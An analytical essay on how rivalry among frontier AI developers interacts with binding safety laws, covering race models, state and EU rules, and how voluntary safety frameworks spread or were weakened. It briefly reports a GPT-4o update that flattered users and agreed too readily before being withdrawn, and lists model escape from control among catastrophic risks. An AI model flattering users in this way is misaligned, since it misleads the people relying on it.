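# Competition between frontier AI developers and binding regulation: whether they reinforce or displace each other

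## What the question asks and which rules now bind developers

A frontier developer, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest current capability. Frontier developers compete mainly by building more capable models and releasing them before their rivals do. Until recently, nearly all their safety promises were voluntary commitments, which the law does not require and a developer can withdraw. Legislatures in the European Union, California, New York and Illinois have now added binding regulation, meaning legal duties backed by a penalty or a power to stop the activity.

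Britain has no statute on frontier models, so developers can choose whether to submit new models to its AI Security Institute, a government testing body. In September 2026, a legal briefing on Mondaq reported that Anthropic had decided not to submit Claude Mythos 5.1 for testing before release, and described this as a first for a major model. If the law had required submission, Anthropic would have risked a penalty.

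Competition and law both affect how much safety work a developer does. They can operate side by side, as they have for decades in other industries. Boeing and Airbus compete for large airline orders, but neither can put a new type of airliner into service until aviation authorities certify the design. Drug companies race to treat the same disease, and all of them need a regulator's approval before they can sell a drug.

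It is harder to tell whether the effects of competition and regulation on safety add together. An airline can learn from a certificate that a design meets the legal standard, but nobody can learn from it how much testing the manufacturer would have done without the regulator, or whether the manufacturer now does less voluntary testing because buyers ask only for the certificate.

### Competing on speed and competing on safety

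The answer depends partly on whether developers are competing on speed or on safety, and a company can do both at once. Competition on speed tends to reduce safety effort because longer testing gives rivals time to release first. If rivals cut safety effort because each fears losing ground to the others, the result is a race to the bottom. Developers competing on safety copy or outdo each other's safety practices to win customers, staff or trust, which people in the field call a race to the top.

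Developers can compete on safety only if someone can reward the careful ones. Business customers are the most obvious candidates. A bank that builds a service on another company's model is exposed to that model's failures, so it has a reason to ask for test results before it signs. Skilled researchers can choose among employers and may refuse to work for a reckless one. Investors lose money if an accident leads to lawsuits or a forced withdrawal. Journalists don't buy from developers, but they alert those who do to incidents and broken promises.

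All these people can respond only to what they can see, and outsiders can rarely check what a developer says about its own testing. A law can help competition here. California's Senate Bill 53, reproduced in AGORA's archive of AI legislation as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), includes a legislative finding that greater transparency "can also advance accountability, competition, and public trust". It also forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. If that ban works, customers have somewhat better grounds for believing a safety claim.

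Lawyers already expect frontier AI rules to work partly through developers' customers. Falcon Rappaport & Berkman's *New York's RAISE Act Is Now Law* says most New York businesses fall outside the state's frontier AI law but may feel its effects through vendor diligence, the checks a buyer makes on a supplier. Jonathan Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, advises companies to review their contracts with AI developers for new safety and reporting obligations. This advice isn't evidence that any customer has switched to a safer developer.

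### A test for stacking and crowding out

Regulation and private effort stack if a developer chooses to put the same or more effort into safety when the law becomes stricter, and regulation crowds out private effort if the developer chooses to put in less. Economists would call these cases complements and substitutes, although strictly "complements" applies only when effort rises.

Suppose a developer does 10 units of safety work without any law, and a new law then requires 4 units of work that the developer was not doing.

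| | Newly compelled work | Chosen work (*s*) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the law | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| No crowding out | 4 | 10 | 14 |
| Partial crowding out | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| Full crowding out | 4 | 6 | 10 |

For each compelled unit, the developer gives up nothing if there is no crowding out, half a unit if crowding out is partial and a whole unit if it is full. Outcomes outside the table are also possible. If *s* rises to 11, perhaps because customers can now compare developers, the total is 15. If *s* falls to 5, the total is 9, so the law has done harm.

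The totals assume that a compelled unit protects people as well as a chosen one, but it may not. If the law compels paperwork worth half as much as the testing it replaces, partial crowding out leaves 8 chosen units plus 4 compelled units worth only 2. The total is then 10, the same as without the law, instead of 12.

The first of two complications in applying the test to a real company is that a law may compel something the developer already does. If 4 of the original 10 units were tests that the law now requires, and the developer carries on as before, nothing has changed in the laboratory. Reclassifying those 4 units from "chosen" to "compelled" and reporting full crowding out would be a mistake, because *s* falls only if the developer stops or shrinks something. In such a case, the law removes the option of stopping the tests later, which could matter a lot in a year when a rival pulls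 ahead.

A law's effect also depends on what the developer would have done without it, which nobody observes. Safety budgets tend to grow as companies grow and as their models become more dangerous. If *s* goes from 10 to 12 in the year after a law takes effect, but would have gone to 15 without it, the law has crowded out 3 units even though *s* rose. Safety effort has no agreed unit, so researchers have to rely on partial signs, such as how long a developer tests before release, how many people it assigns to the work, and whether it tightens or loosens its published policies.

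### Influence in the other direction

So far the law has come first and developers have responded to it. But developers' voluntary efforts also affect how strict the law is, and safety frameworks are the clearest example. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangers it tests its models for and which safeguards it applies at each level of risk. A typical framework lists dangerous capabilities, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon, and commits the developer to particular protections once a model has those capabilities.

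Developers were writing these frameworks before any state required them. California's legislature found in SB 53 that the major developers had already made frameworks an industry best practice, but that not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act contains an almost identical finding. The voluntary practice probably made the laws easier to pass by giving legislators a model to copy and making it hard for the leading companies to call the duty unworkable.

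Voluntary effort can also lower *r*, because a developer that behaves well, or appears to, gives legislators a reason to wait. Voluntary action that delays, weakens or prevents a law is called forestalling.

Because competition and regulation affect each other, a count of safety measures is weak evidence of either effect. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, counts 12 companies that published or updated a safety framework in 2025. It adds that most risk management remained voluntary, though a few jurisdictions were starting to make some practices legal requirements. But the bill that became SB 53 entered the California legislature in January 2025, and the governor signed it that September. Some of the 12 companies may have been acting on their own initiative, and others preparing for a legal duty they expected.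 A frightening incident could also increase both voluntary effort and lawmakers' support for regulation, without either causing the other.

### The rules as of December 2026

Four sets of rules matter most for frontier developers. The duties set by the European Union and California are in force. New York's duties and the first of Illinois's begin on January 1, 2027.

| Rule | Start date | Who it covers | Main duty |
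|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 1, 2026 | Developers of models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train; the framework duty applies only above $500 million in annual revenue | Publish a safety framework and comply with it; report critical safety incidents within 15 days |
| New York RAISE Act | January 1, 2027 | Same thresholds, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Same framework duty; report incidents within 72 hours; large developers register with the state |
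| Illinois SB 315 | January 1, 2027 (registration); January 1, 2028 (framework and audit) | Same thresholds, for models developed, deployed or operating in Illinois | As in New York, plus a yearly audit of large developers by an independent third party |
| EU AI Act, duties for general-purpose models | August 2, 2025 | Providers of general-purpose models on the EU market, with heavier duties for models that pose "systemic risk" (presumed above 10²⁵ operations) | Document the model; for systemic-risk models, also evaluate and reduce the risks and report serious incidents |

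The three state laws all define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human supervision, or a model's escape from control. Much of what people mean by AI safety lies outside this definition. A developer could comply with all three laws while moving staff away from other safety work, such as protecting teenagers who talk to chatbots, and a tally of work on catastrophic risk would not show that loss.

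None of the three state laws requires a licence like those aircraft makers and drug companies need. California requires a large developer to publish a summary of its risk assessments before or at release, but no official has to approve the model, and the state judges the developer against a framework the developer wrote. New York comes a little closer, because a large developer may not operate a frontier model there without a current disclosure statement. That statement lists the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts but includes nothing about the model's safety.

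The American fines are modest for companies of this size. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of the revenue threshold for a large developer. New York and Illinois can fine developers up to $3 million for repeat violations. The EU act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If the American laws change how developers behave, publicity and the risk of being found dishonest will probably be bigger reasons than the fines.

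New York is still building its enforcement capacity. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* describes a new state office that will oversee the large developers and a research centre at Binghamton University that will help the office review their frameworks. The state's attorney general announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on November 17, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*.

Illinois has made the largest addition. It is the third state with such a law and the first to require independent audits (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). By contrast, the California and New York laws and parts of the EU act generally require developers to assess and disclose how they manage risk (Cooley, *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation*, 2026). In Illinois, the auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and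 the developer may not tie payment to the audit's result. The auditor reports on whether the developer has substantially complied with the act, and the developer must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

Because the three state laws overlap, *r* is less than three times as high as it would be under one. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) says that developers already complying with the California and New York laws should expect no significant new spending under the Illinois act for more than a year, because the duties are so similar. The larger increase comes in 2028, when Illinois starts to require audits. Evidence on how developers respond to these laws is still limited, because California's has been in force for only eleven months and any evidence from the Illinois audits is more than a year away.

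US federal law has no equivalent. On December 2, 2026, Keith (2026) wrote in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that states were acting without comprehensive federal legislation. Tam notes that the administration has preferred voluntary safeguards, such as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, and that the mandatory proposals in Congress have not become law. The best-known proposal, the FRONTIER Act, is under revision, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. With one party about to control Congress and the other holding the White House, Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) calls the scope and timing of any statute uncertain.

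The federal government has not removed the state rules either. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) lists the main attempts of the past year as an executive order, a legislative framework and a proposed agency statement, none of which is a statute. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts (displaces) it, however, so an act of Congress could lower *r* for developers in California as well as raise it.

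## Why racing developers spend too little on safety, and what a common rule changes

A developer that skips a month of testing keeps the whole advantage of releasing a month early, but if its AI system causes a disaster, rivals and the public suffer too. That alone would lead developers to test too little, even if they all feared a disaster. Rivalry makes the problem worse because each developer also has to guess how much testing the others will skip. Economists and AI researchers have built mathematical models of such races to study what reduces safety effort and what happens when everyone has to follow the same rule. The numbers in these models are assumptions that nobody has measured in real developers.

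### Teams that can trade safety for speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine *n* teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. They assume that:

1. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
2. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins.
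3. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level. Otherwise it causes a disaster.
4. A team gets 1 if it wins and its AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works.

Enmity, *e*, ranges from 0, where a team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, where it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The maximum *μ* measures how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. If *μ* is large, teams usually differ so much in ability that giving up a little safety rarely changes who wins.

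The authors look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by departing alone. In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Suppose one team lowers its safety level by a tiny amount *ε*. Its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*, and beating a rival is worth its safety level times *e*. On the other side, it had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and in that case its AI is now more likely to fail, which costs it *ε*/*n*. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

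safety level = *μ* / (*e* × *n*), or 1 if that is more than 1.

The number of teams matters because a team's own recklessness hurts it only if it wins. With more rivals, each team wins less often, so cutting safety does it less expected harm but gives it the same advantage. At *μ* = 1 and full enmity, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5 and face a 50% chance of disaster, while five teams choose 0.2 and face an 80% chance.

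What the teams know about each other changes these results, sometimes in surprising ways. The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster when enmity is 0.5:

| What each team knows | Two teams, *μ* = 1 | Five teams, *μ* = 1 | Two teams, *μ* = 5 | Five teams, *μ* = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 56% | 72% | 3.0% | 1.3% |
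| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 9.7% | 21.9% |

The race is never more dangerous when teams are ignorant of capabilities than when they know them. When everyone knows everyone's capability, the leader takes risks if the runner-up is close behind, and more teams make a close runner-up more likely. When teams know only their own capability, the weak teams take the risks. In that case, adding teams makes the race safer if skill matters a lot, because a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one.

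In the model, the dangerous information is about who is ahead. A safety framework describes a developer's tests and safeguards, so this result isn't an argument against disclosure laws such as California's. A detailed risk assessment might also reveal who is ahead, though.

### More firms, more resources and a prize worth less than nothing

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that can do a wide range of mental work at or above human level. Each firm divides a limited stock of resources between speed and safety. Putting more into speed raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first. Putting more into safety lowers the risk of "doom", an existential catastrophe, but delays the firm's arrival at AGI.

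If more firms share the same total industry resources, each firm devotes a larger part of its resources to speed. AGI then arrives sooner, and the risk of doom when it arrives is higher.

In the model, achieving AGI has a positive expected value for a firm below a critical market size and a negative one above it, yet firms still race above it. Dziuda explains in an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the authors work, that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had stayed in the market, so it may as well take part and hope to win. This could explain how someone can warn sincerely about catastrophic AI while spending billions to build it, although someone who doesn't believe the warnings could behave the same way.

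Giving each firm more resources always speeds up AGI in this model, but the effect on the risk of doom depends on the number of firms. Below the critical market size, extra resources can reduce the risk because each firm can do more safety work alongside its capability work, while above that size they raise it. A limit on computing power could therefore make a race between two or three firms more dangerous. Dziuda suggests combining limits on the number of competitors with support for those that remain.

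If one firm can credibly commit to moving more cautiously, its rivals should slow down in response, and all of them may end up better off. A firm therefore has a selfish reason to support regulation that binds its rivals too.

### A worked example

A small example makes these effects easier to follow. It is an illustration made for this text, and its numbers come from neither paper.

Each of *n* developers divides one unit of effort, putting *x* into speed and the rest into safety. A developer's chance of winning is its own *x* divided by the sum of everyone's. The winner's system fails with probability equal to the winner's *x*. Success gives the winner a payoff of 1, and failure gives every developer, including those that lost the race, a payoff of −1.

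Let *X* be the sum of all developers' speeds and *Q* the sum of their squares. A developer with speed *x* has an expected payoff of [*x*(1 − *x*) − *Q*] / *X*. The first term, *x*(1 − *x*)/*X*, is its chance of winning with a system that works, and the second, *Q*/*X*, is the chance that the winning system fails, whoever wins. If each developer picks its best *x* given the others' choices, they all choose *x* = *k*/(*k* + 2), where *k* = (*n* − 1)/*n*.

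| Developers | Speed each chooses, and chance of failure | Expected payoff each | Payoff from leaving the race |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.20 | +0.20 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.20 |
| 4 | 0.273 | −0.09 | −0.25 |
| 5 | 0.286 | −0.14 | −0.27 |

The critical market size is three. With five developers, each expects to lose 0.14 and would prefer that the race had never started. Leaving would be even worse, because although the other four would ease off slightly, to 0.273, the developer that left would bear the same loss from a failure and have no chance of the prize.

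A common cap of 0.10 on speed lowers the chance of failure from 29% to 10% and raises each of the five developers' expected payoff from −0.14 to +0.08. Yet each would break the cap if it could do so alone, because secretly raising its speed to about 0.22 would increase its expected payoff to +0.13. The other four would be left with almost nothing, and the chance of failure would rise to 14%. If all five reason this way, they return to a speed of 0.286.

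The example makes the cap look better than it would in practice because it assumes nobody loses anything when AI arrives later. Under that assumption, a lower cap is always better, even if it makes development very slow. A real regulator would have to weigh the lower risk against delays to medicines and other benefits.

With only two developers, one can make both better off by slowing down alone. If it credibly cuts its speed from 0.20 to 0.10, its rival's best reply is about 0.155. The rival slows down because it can now do so and still have a good chance of winning, and its own failure would still harm it. The first developer's payoff rises from +0.20 to +0.22, and the rival's rises from +0.20 to +0.38.

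The rival's safety effort rose from 0.80 to about 0.845, although nobody compelled it to do more. The rival would have reacted the same way if a law rather than a promise had made the first developer slow down. The first developer's compelled effort would then have increased the rival's voluntary effort instead of replacing it.

One developer's restraint has much less effect when it has many rivals. If one of five developers cuts its speed to 0.10, the other four slow only from 0.286 to 0.273. The careful developer's payoff falls from −0.14 to −0.18, while its rivals do better. A small cut, to 0.25, would leave its payoff about the same.

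### What law adds to a promise

Even the two-developer bargain depends on the rival believing the promise. Once the rival has settled on 0.155, the developer that promised 0.10 could raise its payoff from +0.22 to +0.27 by going back up to about 0.18. A rival that foresees this won't slow down. A voluntary commitment therefore does little here, even if the people who wrote it are sincere.

A binding rule, like a private commitment, changes what rivals expect a developer to do, but the law is what makes the expectation credible. A rule also distributes the gains differently. If a law holds both developers to 0.10, each expects +0.35. That is far better than the +0.22 a developer would expect from slowing down alone, but slightly worse than the +0.38 its rival would expect from that one-sided promise. A careful developer therefore has more reason to want the law than a rival that can profit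 from its restraint.

In the five-firm race, a developer that breaks the cap gains about 0.054 of the prize, so the cap is credible only if the expected penalty is larger than that. If the prize were worth $100 billion, the expected penalty would have to exceed $5.4 billion. The state laws' fines are far smaller, at most $3 million per violation. Under the EU's 3% limit, only a company with a worldwide turnover above $180 billion could face a fine that large. None of these laws sets a speed cap, so the comparison only gives a sense of scale. A power to block releases would work without such large fines, because a developer that can't release its system can't collect the prize.

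Private contracts might also supply some credibility. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, by Bova, Müller and Harack, extends the model of Armstrong and colleagues to one in which every firm pledges to donate part of any enormous profits. Winning then matters less, which has the same effect on safety as lower enmity. If the pledge covers half the prize, and firms see the donations as 40% as bad as a disaster, effective enmity falls by 37.5%. The pledge takes effect only once every competitor has signed, so no firm gives up profits alone.

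Firms have most to gain from joining the agreement when the race is most dangerous. But the winner pays only after it has won, and Bova and colleagues acknowledge that by then it might be powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings and keep the money. A rule on testing or development speed applies during the race, while the state can still enforce it.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) uses a more detailed model and also finds a large gap between the effects of one firm's promise and a rule for all. In the model, three labs divide their computing power between research on stronger models, safety research and customers. They start with AI that can automate machine learning engineering and finish with AI that outperforms human scientists in every field. Racing labs take 18 months to get there, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule on research,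 chosen to maximise their joint payoff, they take 69 months and the chance falls to 4.1%. If only one lab adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow down partially, and the industry gets only part of the benefit.

The direction of Gan's result is more trustworthy than its size. The 18 months and the 75% are inputs he took from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and he doesn't present them as estimates. He also attributes most of the excess speed to the contest for commercial leadership, but that depends on how he set up the model. He assumed that racing labs put half their computing power into research, then made the contest strong enough to produce that choice.

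In his model, how much a common rule helps depends on what it covers. Forcing every lab to devote 25% of its computing power to safety, five times the baseline, lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 53.6%. That is a large improvement, but far less than a limit on research achieves, because each lab still gains as much as before by speeding up. Gan makes the same criticism of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which provides for safety audits but has no speed limit or penalties. The state laws have penalties but no speed limit, so on this model they could reduce risk through better safety work while leaving the race largely intact.

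Developers don't always need a law to slow down. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two profit-seeking firms that can change speed at any time. A safety threshold, set for example by the state of research on controlling AI, rises steadily. If the more advanced firm gets ahead of it, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. The paper mainly studies equilibria in which firms react to current capabilities and the threshold. Among these, racing is the only equilibrium when the risk is low. At intermediate risk, pacing (slowing down to let safety catch up) is also an equilibrium. When the risk is high, racing is no longer one.

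At intermediate risk, a law might only need to convince each firm that the other will pace, after which neither would want to race. At low risk, firms would always prefer to race, so the law would have to keep punishing them. "Low" here describes the risk to the firms, since Fudenberg and Koh count only lost profits. Two firms could therefore rationally race towards a disaster that harmed the public far more than it harmed them.

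Firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model need to see what their rivals are doing. If a firm can develop a model in secret and reveal it only at deployment, it can build a bigger lead before its rival reacts, so it is more tempted to break a pacing arrangement. Armstrong and colleagues find that information makes races more dangerous, but in their model teams choose their safety level once, so knowing a rival's strength can only affect how hard they race. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm can stay slow for as long as its rival does, and information lets it check that the rival is still slow. Disclosure of internal capabilities is therefore more useful alongside a rule or an understanding about speed than in a race without one.

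### Customers, liability and the value of delay

Customers may see safety as part of what they are buying, whereas the argument so far assumes that it is a handicap in the race. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (October 2026) models a provider whose business customers bear costs related to the model's safety. A safer model is worth more to them, so the provider can charge higher access fees and has a commercial reason to invest in safety. Competition among the customers generally increases this investment. The result doesn't cover competition among providers, so we can't infer from it what happens when a provider can win the market by arriving first.

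The worked example suggests that customers do more for safety when they pay careful developers during the race than when they enlarge the winner's prize. Suppose customers pay the winner a premium proportional to its safety, so that a working system is worth 1 + (1 − *x*) instead of 1. Five developers still choose a speed of 0.286, because the premium rewards care but also makes winning more valuable, and in this example the two effects cancel exactly. Suppose instead that every developer earns up to 0.1 during the race, depending on how safe it is, whether or not it wins. The five then slow down to about 0.24.

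Customers also care about some failures more than others. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that fierce competition should lead companies to invest considerably in preventing many types of accident, and that this investment is hard to separate from ordinary product quality. A model that makes fewer mistakes is both safer and easier to sell. But the paper argues that frontier companies neglect forward-looking research on catastrophic tail risks, meaning very unlikely events with enormous losses. Its evidence includes reports that leading firms rushed their tests for dangerous capabilities. These reports fit the theory, but they can't show how much those firms would have tested without rivals.

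The race models also assume that everyone suffers when one developer's system fails. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains that this is so damaging because a loss that hits a developer whether it wins or not doesn't affect its decision to race. The harm from many failures is less widely shared. For example, if a chatbot gives a bank's customers false information, its supplier may lose the contract to a rival.

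If only the developer whose system failed loses 1 in the worked example, five developers choose 0.22 instead of 0.286, and each expects +0.11. A rival's failure no longer harms them, and they would lose nothing by staying out. Liability law can push a real market in this direction by making the developer that caused the harm pay for it, but it can't do so fully when a catastrophe costs more than the company is worth.

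People in a race may take risks even when they would bear the losses themselves. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. The unsafe choice brought faster progress and more money straight away, but it added to a private risk that could reach 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Early habits, the opponent's behaviour and fear of falling behind all led participants towards unsafe choices, so appetite for risk didn't fully explain those choices. A company with lawyers, a board and insurers may behave differently from two people playing a game, but the experiment gives reason to doubt that private losses alone would stop a race.

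*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about liability in a different way. In its model, two firms decide whether to launch an AI system now or test it first. Liability can bring the firms' joint interest into line with society's, but it doesn't remove the race, because each firm can still gain by launching before the other. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci see a case for direct regulation based on risk if policymakers can't shrink the advantage of launching first.

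In their model, competition can also make firms too slow. When two systems are built in similar ways, each firm can learn from the other's launch whether its own system is likely to be safe, so each has a reason to let the other go first. If private testing is imprecise and the advantage of being first is modest, fewer firms launch early than would be best for the two of them together. If that advantage is strong, the firms race to the bottom instead. A regulator that tried to prevent hasty launches in a market where firms were already waiting would add delay for little benefit.

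A slower race also does not automatically lead to safer systems. Gan separates the danger of training a stronger model from the danger of having the current one in use, which grows every month. Delay reduces the total danger only if safety researchers learn enough in the extra time to outweigh the longer exposure. In his baseline, a year of safety research cuts the hazard at every later stage to about 36% of what it would have been, so delay greatly reduces the total danger. A law that slowed training but led developers to shrink their safety teams could therefore lose much of its benefit.

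## What competition on safety has produced without law

Frontier developers' record since 2023 is the best evidence of how much competition on safety can achieve alone. Governments asked for promises throughout that period, and companies could see that laws might follow, but until recently few developers risked a fine for doing less.

### The argument for a race to the top

Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, has made the best-known case for competing on safety. The values statement on its website describes a dynamic in which "AI developers must compete to develop the most safe and secure AI systems". On Lex Fridman's podcast in November 2024, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, described the aim as "setting things up so that all of us can be the good guy".

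Amodei's example was interpretability, research into what happens inside a model. Some researchers joined Anthropic because it worked on this, and the company encouraged them to give that reason to the employers they had turned down. Other companies then started interpretability teams. By Amodei's account, Anthropic lost an advantage and had to find something new to lead in, but the field gained.

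For a safety practice to spread through competition, outsiders must be able to see it, and someone whose opinion matters to the company must value it. It must also be affordable, or the developer will fall behind while waiting for the reward. Rivals must then copy the practice itself, not just the announcement. Interpretability research does well on all of these conditions because researchers publish their results, recruits care about it, and a small team costs little compared with training a large model. But it may also help a company build better products, so we can't tell from its spread whether rivals would copy a practice that only slows them down.

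Competition also helps correct faults that customers notice. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, within days because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. Users noticed the fault and disliked it, and OpenAI could easily restore the earlier version. Customers cannot see a weakness that would let a thief copy the model or help a terrorist build a weapon, and they would probably learn of it only after the harm was done.

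### How safety frameworks spread

Anthropic often cites its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, as evidence that the approach works. Other developers did follow, at very different speeds.

| Developer | First published framework | Months after Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 | 0 |
| OpenAI | December 2023 | 3 |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024 | 8 |
| Meta, Microsoft, Amazon | February 2025 | 17 |
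| xAI | February 2025 (draft), August 2025 (final) | 17 and 23 |

OpenAI and Google DeepMind provide the best evidence that developers copied Anthropic's safety policy. Both published policies with the same basic structure before they had a deadline. Even in these cases, rivalry wasn't the only influence, because the British government had asked leading developers to publish their safety policies ahead of its Bletchley Park summit in November 2023.

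The companies that published later had a deadline. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised governments that they would publish safety frameworks before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI all published theirs that month. If pressure from customers or recruits had been the main cause, the dates would probably have been more scattered. Breaking the promise carried no penalty, so publishing still counts as voluntary, but governments had organised the commitment.

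Some safety frameworks changed what companies did. In May 2025, Anthropic switched on stricter security and stronger protections against biological weapons misuse when it released Claude Opus 4, as its policy required once it could no longer rule out the relevant capability. OpenAI took a similar step in July 2025, when it treated ChatGPT agent as highly capable in biology. OpenAI may have been following Anthropic, or both companies' models may have become dangerous enough to trigger the safeguards at about the same time.

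### How much the promises contained, and how well companies kept them

Companies can publish a promise much more easily than they can keep it. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) checked 16 companies against eight commitments that the Biden administration secured from them. Seven companies signed in July 2023, eight more that September, and Apple in July 2024. The commitments covered internal and external testing, information sharing, security, labelling of AI-generated content, public reporting and research.

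Wang and colleagues split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the original wording. One is whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. A company got a point if documents it had published by the end of 2024 gave enough evidence. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 indicators (83%), and Apple lowest, with four (13%).

The weakest area was the security of model weights, the files of numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. The 16 companies averaged 17%, and 11 of them, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero. One would expect trouble here from the race-to-the-top argument, because good security is expensive and customers can't see much of it.

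The method may make the companies' conduct look somewhat worse than it was. A company may protect its weights well and say little about it, because a detailed description could help an attacker. Some of the companies did little or no model development, and Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. But unpublished security work, however good, is of little use to customers trying to reward careful developers.

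Companies that signed early tended to score higher, and so did members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the largest developers. All six members scored at least 60%. Membership might encourage companies to copy each other, but large developers also have more staff to do the work and write about it. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report what they changed because of a commitment. Without such reports, a high score could reflect work that a company would have done anyway.

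Safety frameworks are more detailed than the White House commitments, but they leave a lot out. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies' risk management, scored twelve developers' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted partly from aviation, nuclear power and finance. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%.

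A developer that adopted the best practice found anywhere in the group on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median.

| Area | Median | Best practices combined |
|---|---|---|
| Governance (who decides and who checks) | 20% | 75% |
| Treatment (which safeguards apply) | 21% | 54% |
| Identification (which dangers to look for) | 16% | 47% |
| Analysis (how much risk is too much) | 17% | 39% |

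If developers routinely copied each other's best practices, the two columns would be close together. The gap is largest in governance, where seven of the twelve developers scored zero on internal audit and the median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was also zero. Developers must know of these practices, because companies in other industries have used internal audit and others like it for decades. One possible explanation is that managers are slow to copy a practice that gives someone else the power to stop them.

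Competition can spread a safety practice only after some developer has adopted it, and on some criteria no developer had a good one. A developer that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would therefore have scored only 54%. No developer reached 25% for defining how much risk it would tolerate, and most scored near zero on looking for dangers they hadn't already listed.

These scores measure written frameworks, and a developer may do more than its framework promises, or less. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that scoring involves subjective judgement. The scores also compare a young industry with much older ones. The industry's youth makes the gap between developers harder to explain, because a direct competitor had already adopted the better practices or at least put them in writing.

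### Promises that depend on rivals

Stelling and colleagues found that some frameworks had weakened without a clear explanation. The company that had started the race to the top later made the most important retreat.

Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pausing the training of more capable models if it lacked adequate safeguards for them. Version 3.0, in effect from February 24, 2026, dropped that commitment. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy relies more on disclosure, with published roadmaps of planned safety work and regular risk reports.

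Anthropic mainly argued that a pause by one developer could make the world less safe. If the others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the developer that paused could no longer do safety research on the most capable models. Anthropic also argued that no company could meet some of the strictest requirements alone, such as protecting a model from theft by the most capable governments, and that the political climate had turned against regulation.

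The first argument fits the five-developer race in the previous section, where one developer's restraint barely slowed the other four and left that developer worse off. The condition about a lead also makes sense, because a developer far ahead can accept some delay. But any developer in a close race could make the same argument, and outsiders can't easily tell whether it cares about safety or only about sales. A promise to pause is most useful when a developer has the most to lose by pausing, and Anthropic withdrew its promise as competition was intensifying.

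Other developers had already made some of their promises conditional. OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025 and announced that it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. To do so under the framework, OpenAI must confirm what the rival has done, judge that the adjustment wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and acknowledge the adjustment publicly. It must also keep its safeguards "at a level more protective than the other AI developer".

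Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as revised in February 2025, is less specific, stating that the company's adoption of the framework's protocols "may depend on whether such protocols are adopted across the field". Anthropic's policy of October 2024 also allowed the company to lower its required safeguards if a rival passed a dangerous capability threshold without equivalent protection. Anthropic promised that it would then acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government to regulate.

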